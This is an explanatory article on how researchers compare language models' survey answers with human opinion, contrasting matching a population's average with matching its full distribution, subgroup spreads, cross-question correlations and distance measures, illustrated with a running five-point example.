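# Matching averages or distributions when aligning AI models to public opinion

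## What it means to match a model to public opinion

A language model will usually answer a survey question if asked. Since about 2023, researchers have compared such answers with those of real respondents, and some have prompted or trained models to bring the two closer. Some want a cheap substitute for surveys, while others want widely used chatbots to reflect the views of the public that uses them. Both groups have to decide what counts as a match. A model can match a population's average answer, the full spread of its answers, or the spread within each of its subgroups, and it can succeed at one of these while failing completely at another.

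Suppose a survey asks how far people agree with some policy, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Forty percent answer 1, ten percent answer 2, nobody answers 3, ten percent answer 4 and forty percent answer 5. As shares, the distribution is (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40), and the mean is 0.40×1 + 0.10×2 + 0.10×4 + 0.40×5 = 3. A model that answers 3 every time matches this mean exactly, even though nobody in the population gave that answer.

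A response distribution is the share of a population's or a model's answers that falls on each option of a question. The pooled distribution is the response distribution of the whole population, with all groups combined. The target population is the set of people whose opinions the developer wants the model to reflect. The choice of target population can be almost accidental. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers into one test of models, and the default target for each dataset is whoever took part. For some questions, that means American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

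Real models can also vary too little, though less severely than the model that always answers 3. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people who had played economic games or filled in personality questionnaires, and reported averages and spreads for seven of the best performers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human mean, missing it by an average of 0.26 human standard deviations over nine tasks, but it also had the narrowest spread of the seven, at 0.53 of the human standard deviation. Centaur-70B, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, missed the mean by more (0.38) but kept 0.93 of the spread. These tasks didn't measure political opinions, so the results may not carry over to polls. Still, ranking these models by their averages would put the wrong one first for anyone who cares about diversity of response.

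### Four ways to read a distribution from a model

Survey researchers get a response distribution by counting how many people chose each answer. A model has no respondents to count, so researchers use one of four procedures to get its distribution.

The oldest method uses token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and before producing each one the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researcher labels the options A to E, stops the text just before the answer, and looks up the probabilities of the five letters. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gives the standard formula. If ℓₖ is the log probability of option k, the model's share for that option is exp(ℓₖ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all the options. The division is needed because some of the probability always lands on tokens that are not options. Companies return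 only the most likely tokens (100 from OpenAI and 10 from AI21 at the time), so the researchers had to put an upper bound on the probability of any option missing from the list. A more serious problem, which *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) repeats from earlier work, is that these distributions are usually much sharper than human ones, with most of the probability on a few answers.

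Repeated sampling asks the model the same question many times and counts the replies. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) calculates an option's share by dividing the number of replies that chose it by the number of valid replies. When the answer is a single token and the sampling temperature is 1, the shares converge on the token probabilities as the number of samples grows. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, a model whose token probabilities matched the five-point example would give about (0.44, 0.06, 0, 0.06, 0.44). *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used that temperature with five samples per question. Five samples can only produce shares in steps of 0.2, so on any one question each ten-percent group in the example would get a share of either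 0 or at least 0.2.

A third approach is to build synthetic respondents. The researcher writes a profile of a person (age, country, education, perhaps values), tells the model to answer as that person, and repeats this for thousands of profiles whose mix resembles the target population. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes getting the mix right as necessary but not sufficient for valid responses. The profiles may not help. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the American part of the World Values Survey and found no clear overall gain from adding profiles.

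In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. They compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own. The profile accounted for 19.2% of the variance in the human answers, so people with similar profiles still disagreed a great deal. The models mostly gave the answer typical of the profile. Their answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated human average for the profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the individual participant's answers.

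In the five-point example, the answers have a variance of 3.4. If profiles explained 19.2% of it, a model that gave every profile its exact average would keep the mean of 3 but have a variance of about 0.65, which is a standard deviation of 0.81 compared with 1.84 for people. The two real models' answers varied more with the profile than people's do. Differences between profiles produced a variance of 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, in units of human variance. A model's total spread can therefore look reasonable even when most of it lies between profiles and very little among people who share one. Asking the model again adds little spread, because variation from run to run was only 12% of what the profile leaves unexplained in humans.

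Finally, a researcher can ask the model for the percentages. The model's answer, stated in words or numbers such as "A: 40%, B: 10%", is called a verbalized distribution. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* collected three such answers per question, averaged them, and rescaled any that did not add up to 1.

The choice among these procedures can determine whether a model appears to estimate public opinion better than a uniform guess. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured the share of answers that would have to change for a model's distribution to match the human one. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it verbalized the distribution, 0.278 when it wrote out a string of 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the distribution was taken from its token probabilities. Treating every option as equally likely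 scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did better than a uniform guess with the first two methods and considerably worse with the third.

Those models are old now, but newer models still show a gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads to a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the model put a probability of 0.678 on heads. Yet it could correctly name the type and parameters of most of the distributions they tested. Larger models without special training sampled no better. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of air travel, Llama-3.3-70B listed 34 or 35 destinations when asked for a distribution over flights from one airport, but repeated requests for a single destination produced very few different ones.

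A model could state the distribution (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40) for the five-point question and still answer 3 whenever someone asked it to choose. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore warn against treating token probabilities, sampled answers and self-reported percentages as interchangeable. Self-reported percentages are best treated as a forecast about the population. That may be enough for someone who wants to estimate public opinion, and they can use an ordinary random-number generator to sample answers from the percentages. But the percentages are poor evidence of what a chatbot's users will read.

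### Simulating a population and answering as an assistant

Researchers use a simulator to stand in for a population, for example to pilot a questionnaire or fill a simulated society with agents, while an assistant answers people in its own voice. Both uses rely on the same technology, and often the same model, which is probably why discussions of "representing public opinion" shift so easily from one to the other.

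A simulator of the five-point population should answer 1 in 40% of runs, 2 in 10%, and so on, so that its answers vary as the population's do. If an assistant has the same target, each user who asks about the policy receives one random draw. Two in five hear strong disagreement, two in five hear strong agreement, and none of them learns that the public is split. Many developers want assistants to behave differently. Anthropic, for instance, wants Claude to be even-handed about politics and to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions. A reply that sets out both camps' arguments and declines to pick a side may serve a user well, but it is useless as a simulated survey response because hardly anybody in the population would fill in the form that way. There are arguments for and against having assistants answer proportionally, but the fact that proportional answers make a good simulation does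 not support either side.

*To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) makes a related distinction between simulation alignment, which means matching human behaviour, and outcome alignment, which means achieving better results by some normative standard. For example, a model that simulates a prejudiced committee should reproduce the prejudice, but a model that advises the committee should not.

Some evidence also suggests that training a model for one role can make it worse at the other. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Their score is 100 for a perfect match with the human distribution and 0 for a prediction no better than giving every option equal probability. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points.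 The gain shrank steadily as human answers became more evenly spread (the correlation was −0.94) and became a loss at a normalized entropy of around 0.8. Normalized entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every option is equally popular. The five-point example has a normalized entropy of 0.74, close to the point where tuning stops helping.

I would not read too much into the exact crossing point.

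Hu and colleagues measured base models by their token probabilities and tuned models by their verbalized distributions, so each comparison changes both the training and the method of measurement. Among models with more than ten billion parameters, the tuned versions did better on average, and a tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the best score in the study, 40.8, so tuning does not hurt simulation overall. It hurts specifically on questions where opinion is divided, and on those questions a model that only matches the average is least likely to look like it matches public opinion.

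### Three kinds of pluralism

The first large survey-based tests appeared in 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from American polls, and Durmus and colleagues followed with GlobalOpinionQA, based on surveys from many countries. Both provided distributions of human answers to compare with a model's, but neither established how a model should handle disagreement among respondents.

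*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers to what it means to match a model to public opinion. It defines pluralism as a system's capacity to represent diverse human values and perspectives, and its definitions refer to a model M, a query x and a response y.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if it outputs that whole set: M(x) = W(x). It can do this in a single reply that synthesizes those answers.

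Steerable pluralism is defined relative to a set of attributes, which may be values, schools of thought or groups of people. A model is steerably pluralistic if, given an input and any attribute from the set, its response faithfully reflects that attribute.

Distributional pluralism requires that, for a given prompt x, a model M be "as likely to provide response y as the reference population G". If 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model should produce that opinion 70% of the time (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

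On the five-point question, an Overton-pluralistic reply would present the strong positions on both sides. It would also have to include the milder ones if ten percent counts as a significant swath, a threshold Sorensen and colleagues leave to whoever builds the system. A steerable model would argue for or against the policy, depending on the perspective requested. A distributional model would reproduce the five shares. The model that always answers 3 fails all three tests, even though its mean matches the public's.

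Sorensen and colleagues noted that researchers asking which group a model resembles often compare average responses. They recommended comparing distributions instead, since both groups of people and probabilistic models have distributions over answers. They saw the main application as simulation, for piloting surveys or modelling a population with artificial agents. They were more guarded about general assistants, because a model that matches a population will often express its common opinions even when they are harmful, random variation is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and it is unclear who the target population of something like ChatGPT would be. Ziems and colleagues pointed out that base models partly match the opinions in the text they were trained on, but nobody chose the writers of that text as a target population.

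### Naming the objective and the people

Wu and Bodhwani made this last problem half of a classification in their survey of the field, which covers work up to October 2026. They classify claims that a model is pluralistic by objective and by human reference. The objective can be Overton, steerable or distributional. The human reference is the people whose judgments define success, and it can be an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup. For the distributional objective, the claim takes the form P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M is the model's distribution, P_H is the human one, and g is the declared reference. The claim can't be tested without g, because a national average and the average for people under 30 are different targets even when both come from the same survey.

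They found 70 relevant works, and only 29 specified both an objective and a reference grounded in human data. Some of the 29 pursued more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

| Objective | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The counts depend on Wu and Bodhwani's search and strict inclusion rules, so a zero means only that they found no work that met the rules. Still, no work in their collection examined which views count as reasonable within a particular country or group, a question that would soon arise for an Overton-pluralistic assistant with users in many countries.

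A claim that a model matches public opinion needs to name its reference population, because a model can match the whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose the five-point population consists of two groups of equal size. One answers (0.80, 0.20, 0, 0, 0) and the other (0, 0, 0, 0.20, 0.80), which together give (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40). A model that swaps the two groups' answers reproduces the pooled distribution perfectly but gets each group about as wrong as it could. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a two-option question, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option, and a model that reverses the groups still matches the even split overall.

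## When averages hide polarization

A model that only has to match the average can get the pooled distribution wrong, which even a model that swaps two groups' answers gets right. How far its distribution can differ from the public's depends on the kind of question.

### When the mean is enough

On a yes/no question, the mean determines the pooled distribution of answers. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mean is the share of people who said yes, so a mean of 0.55 can only come from 55% yes and 45% no. A model can't match this mean by always giving the more popular answer, because its mean would then be 1. It has to say yes in 55% of runs, or report 55% when asked what share of people said yes.

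But yes/no questions can discard the strength of people's opinions before anyone calculates a mean. If a pollster offers only "agree" and "disagree", the five-point population splits evenly, and so does a population in which half mildly agree and half mildly disagree.

On an ordered scale with five options, three of the shares can vary freely even when the mean is fixed and the shares must add up to 1. The running example, (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40), has a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.4. A population split evenly across the five options has the same mean and a variance of 2.0. A centrist population such as (0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.15, 0.05) also has a mean of 3, but its variance is 0.7.

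The mean is more informative about the distribution when it lies near one end of the scale. For a mean of m on a scale from 1 to 5, the variance can't exceed (m − 1)(5 − m), a limit reached when everybody answers either 1 or 5. That limit is 0.39 at a mean of 4.9 and 1.75 at a mean of 4.5, but it is 4 at a mean of 3. So a model that matches a mean of 4.9 can't get the distribution very wrong, while one that matches a mean of 3 could predict anything from everybody answering 3 to half answering 1 and half answering 5. Two opposed camps of equal size put the mean in the middle of the scale, where it is least informative.

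Survey questions with unordered options have no meaningful average to match. Suppose a survey asks which of three parties people support and numbers the parties 1, 2 and 3. An even split between parties 1 and 3 gives an average of 2, the same as unanimous support for party 2, and renumbering the parties can change the result. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) left 18 of its 193 survey questions out of an analysis of averages for this reason. A researcher can treat each option as a separate yes/no question and average the answers to each, but the resulting list of averages is just the response distribution.

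### Four things that people call polarization

DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, used two decades of American surveys to test the common claim that the public was becoming more divided. They distinguished four properties: how widely opinions on a question are spread, whether they form two peaks, how far apart social groups are, and how strongly opinions on different questions correlate. They found little evidence for the claim, except on abortion and in the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

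They measured spread by the variance, which is half the average squared difference between the opinions of two people picked at random. That average squared difference is 6.8 in the running example, 4.0 in the even population and 1.4 in the centrist one.

They used kurtosis to detect two peaks. Kurtosis is the average of (x − m)⁴, where m is the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a bell curve, positive when answers bunch around one point, and −2 when they split equally between two points with none elsewhere. They measured it separately because people in the middle can often broker a political deal between the extremes, so an empty middle matters even if the extremes are not very far apart.

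Both measures treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which survey scales don't guarantee. Van Der Eijk (2001) proposed an alternative called agreement A in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, and Ruedin (2023) explains it in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*. A is 1 if everyone picks the same option, 0 if answers divide evenly over all the options, and −1 if half the people choose each end of the scale.

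To calculate A, we cut the distribution into horizontal layers, score each one and average the scores, weighting each layer by the share of answers in it. Within a layer, an option either holds answers or is empty. Take every set of three options in which exactly two hold answers. Let D be the number of sets in which the empty option lies between the other two, and C the number in which it lies outside them. With K options on the scale and S of them occupied, the layer's score is

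[(K − 2)C − (K − 1)D] / [(K − 2)(C + D)] × [1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1)].

If no such set exists, or the empty option is never in between, the first factor is 1.

The running example has two layers. The bottom layer takes 0.10 from each of the four occupied options, for 0.4 of the answers. Only option 3 is empty. Of the six sets that combine it with two occupied options, option 3 lies between the other two in four and outside them in two, so the layer scores (3×2 − 4×4)/(3×6) × 1/4 = −0.139. The top layer contains the remaining 0.30 at each end of the scale, or 0.6 of the answers, and scores −1. Weighting each score by its layer's share of the answers gives 0.4 × (−0.139) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.66.

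The table compares the running example with three other populations. All four have a mean of 3.

| Population | Shares on options 1 to 5 | Variance | Kurtosis | Agreement A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40 | 3.4 | −1.88 | −0.66 |
| Even | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 2.0 | −1.30 | 0 |
| Centrist | 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Two mild camps | 0, 0.50, 0, 0.50, 0 | 1.0 | −2.00 | 0.17 |

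How polarized the two mild camps look depends on the measure. They are the most polarized population in the table by kurtosis, because nobody is in the middle. They are less polarized than the even population by variance and by A, because the camps are only two steps apart. Neither ranking is wrong, so a developer who reports that a model "reproduces polarization" needs to say which measure they used.

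None of these numbers depends on which group each person belongs to. The running example in the previous section had two equal groups with averages of 1.2 and 4.8, so the difference between the groups accounts for 3.24 of the total variance of 3.4. But the same pooled answers could come from a country where region, party and age make no difference to people's answers. DiMaggio and colleagues considered polarization between two groups likely to cause conflict only if the groups' averages are far apart and the members of each group largely agree with each other, since a divided group struggles to act together.

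The remaining property, opinions that line up across questions, can't be seen in any single question. DiMaggio and colleagues asked readers to imagine a public in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the side by tossing a coin each time. Each question alone is as polarized as it can be. Yet nobody can organize around more than one issue at a time, because people who agree on one issue are as likely as not to disagree on the next. DiMaggio and colleagues expected such a country to suffer gridlock rather than civil strife.

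Suppose there are ten questions, and on each one half the public answers 1 and half answers 5. If each person gives the same answer to every question, there are only two patterns of answers. If each person instead picks every answer by coin toss, there are 1,024 equally likely patterns, and two people picked at random agree on five of the ten questions on average. If we average each person's ten answers, half of the first public scores 1 and half scores 5, while the second public's scores cluster around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.63. The second public therefore looks moderate on an overall index, even though its members gave only extreme answers. A model could match the distribution on all ten questions and still reproduce the wrong one of these two publics.

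The dispute over which property of public opinion matters most is partly about politics. In *Partisans without constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) defined polarization as an increase in the correlations between people's attitudes on different issues. By the usual measure, variation in opinion on single issues, Americans had become no more divided over the previous two or three decades, but the electorate seemed to have become more partisan.

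### A purchase experiment with three baselines

In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a consumer experiment that their research group had run in Korea in 2010. The group had never released the data, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The 52 participants, all in their twenties, imagined a weekly shopping trip and looked at three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand, and how many packs. The researchers gave the models each participant's profile and sampled five answers per participant for each promotion.

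They compared the models with three baselines made without any language model:

- The pooled baseline gives the same distribution under every promotion, namely the human answers to all 12 promotions combined. It has a realistic spread but ignores the promotion.
- The mean-only baseline puts all the probability on the human average for the promotion in question. Its average is always exactly right and it has no spread.
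- The uniform baseline treats every possible answer as equally likely.

The results for the number of packs show how much the choice of target matters. The Wasserstein distance in the last column is roughly how many packs each answer would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

| Source of the answers | Average error in the mean | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-only baseline | 0 | 2.665 |
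| Pooled baseline | 0.582 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.726 | 1.810 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.425 | 1.467 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.901 | 1.968 |
| Uniform baseline | 4.481 | 4.623 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human distribution better than any other model, but it was still more than twice as far from the human answers as the pooled baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B matched the human averages best, but three other models matched the distribution better. Two models did worse on distribution than the mean-only baseline. Of the eight that did better, seven scored closer to it than to the pooled baseline, so their answers were more like a single typical quantity for each promotion than the varied quantities a group of shoppers would choose.

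Moon and colleagues conclude that several models approximate the human averages reasonably well but get the distribution wrong. That is generous about the averages, since only one model came within a pack of the human figure and the pooled baseline beat all ten models on that measure too. The mean-only baseline illustrates their point better than any of the models, because it matches the averages perfectly but its distribution is four times as far from the human one as that of a baseline that doesn't account for which promotion people saw. Comparisons are safest within a column, because for two models the published distance between distributions is smaller than the gap between their means, which is mathematically impossible.

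The other two questions in the experiment fit the distinction between kinds of scale. Whether to buy is a yes/no question, and four models answered yes under every promotion. Their average error was 0.048, which implies that about 95% of the human answers were yes. When opinion is that lopsided, even a constant answer nearly matches both the mean and the distribution. Choice of brand has no mean, so the mean-only baseline used the most popular brand instead. The best model beat all three baselines on this question, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence (another measure of distance, with 0 for a perfect match) of 0.014 against 0.074 for the pooled baseline. Part of this success may come from the prompt, which included how each participant divided their preferences among the three brands.

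The pooled baseline also had two advantages. The researchers built it from the same answers they scored it against, and the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, so ignoring them added little error. The models might beat the baseline in an experiment with larger effects. Because the study covered only 52 young Koreans and one product, I would treat it as a clear demonstration of the method but only weak evidence about how models simulate people in general.

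Moon and colleagues cite an early example of compressed spread, a 2024 test in which political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Study and asked it how warmly each would feel towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order of the groups was largely right. But the answers varied too little, especially about racial and religious groups, and simulated Democrats and Republicans disliked each other's side more than real ones did. When the researchers used personal characteristics to predict the ratings, 48% of the estimated effects differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction.

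### Matching every question and missing the camps

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) uses a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees with 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. One of its baselines, which closely resembles the coin-tossing public, drew each answer at random from the human distribution for that question, independently of all the others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, this baseline scored 0.997 for the distributions of single questions but 0.011 for the correlations between questions.

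So a developer could reproduce all 68 distributions almost exactly and still have a population in which no one's answers form a coherent set of views. The same thing happens if a simulator samples each question separately, without any information about the respondent. Synthetic respondents are meant to solve this problem, because the same profile influences every answer.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of the employees and had the models fill in the whole questionnaire. The best score for correlations was 0.81, far better than independent draws, but the answers varied too little. For the median model, the standard deviation on a question was 0.55 of the human value for work performance and 0.47 for engagement. The models avoided the ends of the scale and overused the midpoint. In their answers, 67% of the pairs of related traits failed a standard test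 of whether the questionnaire measures them as distinct traits, compared with 33% in the human data.

The best model's overall score was 0.81, about the same as the 0.82 scored by a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that combines each question's distribution with the correlations between questions. The copula was fitted only to the other 163 employees. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. Averaging the answers of all 37 models for each profile gave an overall score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, because it removed much of the variation between people. The questions are about work and the sample is small, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to political opinion.

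In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had three models simulate respondents to three American surveys, based on each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated in the simulated public as in the real one, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. The simulated voters mostly followed the party line, without the mixture of views that real voters often hold.

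They then adjusted the simulated answers so that every question matched its human distribution exactly. On one survey, this reduced the correlations between answers from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 2.80 to 2.43 times for Gemma-4-26B. Drawing answers independently from each party's distribution made the correlations too weak, at 0.49 times the human level. So even when each question matches its human distribution, the correlations between questions can be far too strong or far too weak, depending on how the developer generates the answers.

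Higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories all lowered the correlations between issues, but mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. With Qwen, the consistency of repeated answers fell to between 33% and 59% of what real people showed over ten days. Bang and colleagues did better by giving each simulated person a fixed level of interest in politics, a fixed set of values, and fixed departures from the party line on particular issues. Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues were then 1.10 times the human level, close to the 1.06 for a second sample of real people. The overall pattern of correlations still had a larger error than a second human sample would.

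Suchecki and Florès found a similar narrowing in Europe. They calculated an effective number of dimensions from the correlations among their 15 attitude questions. This number would be 15 if the answers were all unrelated and 1 if a single scale, such as left-right, determined every answer. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

Success on single questions doesn't predict success on correlations either. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like ten groups in the World Values Survey, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was a prompt describing the group, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. OpinionGPT came closer than prompting to the human distributions on single questions for eight of the ten groups,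 although it often overstated the disagreement within a group.

The researchers then took each group's average answer to every question that had one, and calculated how strongly each pair of questions moved together across the ten groups. They compared the resulting pattern with the human pattern:

| Source of the answers | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 |
| Prompts describing the group | 0.158 |
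| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 |
| One random half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 |

The prompts matched the pattern of correlations better than OpinionGPT did, but both methods scored so far below the human figure that their order hardly matters. OpinionGPT did slightly better on the size of the correlations. A more important limitation is that the test correlates group averages. Average answers to two questions can be correlated across countries and political camps even if individuals' answers are nearly unrelated, so this test is weaker evidence about groups of like-minded people than the one by Bang and colleagues.

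A model can understate disagreement within parties while overstating conflict between them, so whether it seems to make people too similar or too divided depends on which is measured. In the most extreme case that Bang and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1-Sol's simulated partisans had 0.41 times the human standard deviation within each party, a gap between the parties 2.23 times as wide as the real one, and correlations between unrelated issues 4.65 times as strong. However, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for each person in a single call, which may have made its answers more consistent.

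### When a decision needs only the mean

There is still a good case for using means, because they are easy to estimate. With 100 respondents, the standard error of the mean in the running example is 0.18 on the five-point scale. Correlations between questions are harder to estimate. In the same sample, two unrelated questions will typically show a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, by chance, and a survey of 68 questions has 2,278 pairs.

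People also answer survey questions inconsistently. Someone who ticks 4 today might tick 5 next week without having changed their mind. These slips tend to cancel out in the mean, but they add to the variance and weaken the correlations between questions. Perhaps models' answers look too uniform and too coherent because they reflect people's opinions without this noise.

Random error in people's answers can explain only a small part of why the models' correlations are stronger than people's. If people's answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at ρ, random error shrinks the correlation between two different questions to ρ times its true value. For error alone to explain the results of Bang and colleagues, ρ would have to be about 0.63 where the models' correlations were 1.6 times too strong, and about 0.22 where they were 4.6 times too strong. A ρ of 0.22 would mean that people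 answer surveys almost at random. Suchecki and Florès tested the same objection by assuming that as much as half of the variance in human answers was error. A person's profile would then explain about 38% of the variance in the stable part of their answers, far below the 70% and 73% it explained in the two models' answers.

A stronger argument is that many decisions need only a mean. A shop that orders noodles for thousands of customers needs the average number of packs per customer, and the spread hardly affects the total. Or suppose a government has to set a policy at some level c, and each person's loss is the squared distance between c and the level they want. If m is the mean of the levels people want, the average loss is the variance plus (m − c)², so the best choice is m, however divided the public is.

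But the government can't tell from the mean whether people will accept the result. If people tolerate a policy within one point of their own position, a policy set at 3 satisfies 90% of the centrist population, 60% of the even one and 20% of the running example. A simulator that gets the mean right but makes everyone too moderate would lead the government to choose the same policy in all three cases and expect broad support each time.

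Similar distinctions apply to research. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests that simulations could help pilot large policy changes and explore historical or cultural counterfactuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė accept language models for pilot studies that only need the direction of an effect, since most models got the main directions right. Suchecki and Florès accept them for testing questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population.

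The number of people a survey needs to recruit depends on the variance of their answers. In the 2024 test of ChatGPT, the researchers calculated how many partisans a survey would need for a 99% chance of detecting that hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. The estimate from the simulated answers was only 33, because those answers exaggerated the change and had about half the real standard deviation. The estimate from the human data was almost ten times as high.

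Whether an assistant should report an average depends on what the user is asking. If they want to know whether support for a policy has risen since last year, a change in the mean may be a good answer. If they want to know what people think of the policy, reporting the neutral average from the running example would mislead them, since 80% of that population hold one of the two most extreme positions.

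## Measuring the distance between two opinion distributions

A developer who wants a model to match the whole distribution of public opinion, not just its mean, needs a measure of the distance between two distributions. Researchers use several such measures, and the choice can change which of two models looks closer to the public. In the formulas below, a question has K options, pₖ is the share of people who chose option k, and qₖ is the share of the model's answers that chose option k.

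### Four measures

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Total variation distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model gives only answers that nobody in the population gave.

Kullback-Leibler divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

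KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages, over the human answers, the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's actual share and the share the model predicted. Options that nobody chose add nothing. If the model gives a share of zero to an option that even one person chose, the divergence is infinite, which happens easily when a model states its percentages and rounds one of them down to 0%. Swapping the human and model distributions gives a different number, and *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that this could change the conclusion about whether a model represents human opinion.

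Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite because the midpoint is above zero wherever either distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1. Many researchers take its square root and call that the Jensen-Shannon distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) preferred the distance to Kullback-Leibler divergence because it is symmetric and bounded. Papers abbreviate both the divergence and the distance as JSD, so readers have to check which one a score uses.

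None of these three measures changes if the options are shuffled. Wasserstein distance does. Let Pₖ be the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and Qₖ the same for the model. The normalized version is

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ| / (K − 1), summing over every option except the last.

The sum is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting each amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Dividing by K − 1, the length of the scale, keeps the result between 0 and 1. As Williams and colleagues explain, total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two different options are treated as equally far apart. They used Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options and total variation for those with unordered options.

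### Two models in opposite order

The table compares the running example, (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40), with three models. One always answers 3, and one spreads its answers evenly over the five options. The third, (0.75, 0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.15), has two camps and an empty middle like the public, but its answers split 80/20 between the camps instead of 50/50. Divergences are in bits (base-2 logarithms).

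| Measure | Always 3 | Uniform | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| KL(public‖model) | infinite | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| KL(model‖public) | infinite | infinite | 0.37 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Normalized Wasserstein | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Every measure except Wasserstein puts the lopsided model closer to the public than the uniform one. Wasserstein puts it twice as far away.

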